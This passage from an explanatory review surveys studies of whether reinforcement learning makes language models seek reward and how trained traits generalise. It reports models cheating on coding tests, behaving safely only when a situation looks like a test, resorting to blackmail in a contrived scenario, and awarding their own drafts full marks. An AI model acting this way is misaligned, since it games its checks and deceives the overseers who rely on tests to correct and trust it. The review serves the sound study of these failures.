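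The researchers predicted that reward-seeking would grow during RL and, after the coding-style results, that the late checkpoint would show a larger difference in honesty. Both predictions were correct, which is stronger evidence than explaining a known result would have been. But they predicted only the direction, and their theory did not give a figure near 78 points.

The researchers also checked whether the method detects reward-seeking when it should. Redwood Research had separately trained two models in ways that led them to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The method worked less well on a model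 the researchers had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

The trend in o3 might have other explanations. Later checkpoints may have absorbed the documents better, or had more chance to recall them because they reasoned for longer. Højmark and colleagues examined these possibilities and found none adequate. Still, all the evidence for a trend comes from a single RL run, and most of the tasks were short.

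### No effect in Olmo 3

In December 2026 a participant in an AI safety course tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect didn't replicate.

The o3 study compared four checkpoints from one RL run, while the Olmo study compared checkpoints from before and after RL. The OpenAI team retrained all the parameters of each o3 checkpoint, but the Olmo study trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. This difference alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the OpenAI team had used adapters successfully on gpt-oss-120b. Olmo 3 is also less capable than o3 and has probably had much less RL.

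A model may need to understand much about its own training before it can aim at what the grader wants. In that case, the theory would predict a weaker effect in Olmo. But the same explanation could excuse almost any failure to replicate, just as gene flow could excuse a mismatch between a prediction and any population of wasps. To support this explanation, someone would have to show that the effect appears once a model passes a certain level of understanding or amount of RL.

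The Olmo result is also hard to interpret because the method is sensitive to its setup. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warned that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor setup. For now, the two studies show that RL can make a model more responsive to its grader, but they don't show how often this happens.

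### When behaviour spreads beyond the training tasks

Other experiments tested whether behaviour that training rewards in one setting also appears elsewhere. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to misbehave in other ways. One model kept cheating at coding but behaved well in ordinary conversation, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the cheating.

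There was some reason to expect this. Earlier in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had reported that models trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. That result suggested that training on one kind of misbehaviour could lead to others, but not which kinds would appear or how often. Mallen's behavioural selection model came out after MacDiarmid's study and used it as an example, so the study's findings don't count as a successful prediction of that model.

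One way to limit the spread is "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. They hope the model will then learn to follow instructions rather than to defy its developers. This has partly worked, but Puria (2026) argues in *Puria's Shortform* that researchers can't yet predict whether it will. The training might instead strengthen reward-seeking and teach the model to show it only in certain settings.

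Good behaviour can also generalise beyond training. In 2026 OpenAI used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic situations. The trained models improved on most of a large set of independent tests. The researchers were testing whether this would happen, so the result supports a prediction about the direction of change.

*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the main experiment with open models and its own training data. GPT-OSS-20B improved on subjects that the training hadn't covered and on general alignment tests. It also became harder to push into bad behaviour through role-play. Two other models improved much less, so a forecast based on GPT-OSS-20B would have been too high for both. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data weren't good enough for these newer models, or that the models had less room for improvement.

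### Traits that developers didn't reward

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and after RL this reasoning can become strange or apparently meaningless. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that the language can drift without limit when the grader scores only the final answer. Training on worked examples limits the drift. In experiments, drift appeared when models had to learn something that earlier training hadn't prepared them for.

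Researchers had already seen the strange language, so Koller's account did not predict its existence in advance. The account is still useful because it predicts when drift should and shouldn't occur, though not what the new language will look like. In biological terms, selection acts on the answer and leaves the wording free to vary.

A bad trait can also spread without lowering the scores that developers watch. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that in four controlled environments, models learned shortcuts such as behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved as the shortcuts became more common. We would expect this if a shortcut earns reward, as copying hints did in the experiment by Soubki and colleagues.

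Removing the apparent cause of a trait doesn't always remove the trait. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied versions of Google's Gemini that had learned from another model's example answers. Some were confused about the date or resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of questions, deleting the examples left both traits in place, contrary to the obvious prediction, while replacing the answers with ones from a different model removed both. The researchers still don't know which features of the remaining examples pass the traits on.

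Chance can also have a large influence. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, and asked it after each answer to choose its own reward from 0 to 9. All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some versions claimed to have human-like feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and one raised its own scores by announcing that its draft deserved full marks. Half the runs used a different wording when asking for the reward, but runs with the same wording also diverged. Zhong calls it a toy project, and it exaggerates the role of chance because each model's standards could change along with its answers, while an ordinary grader would apply the same standards to every run.
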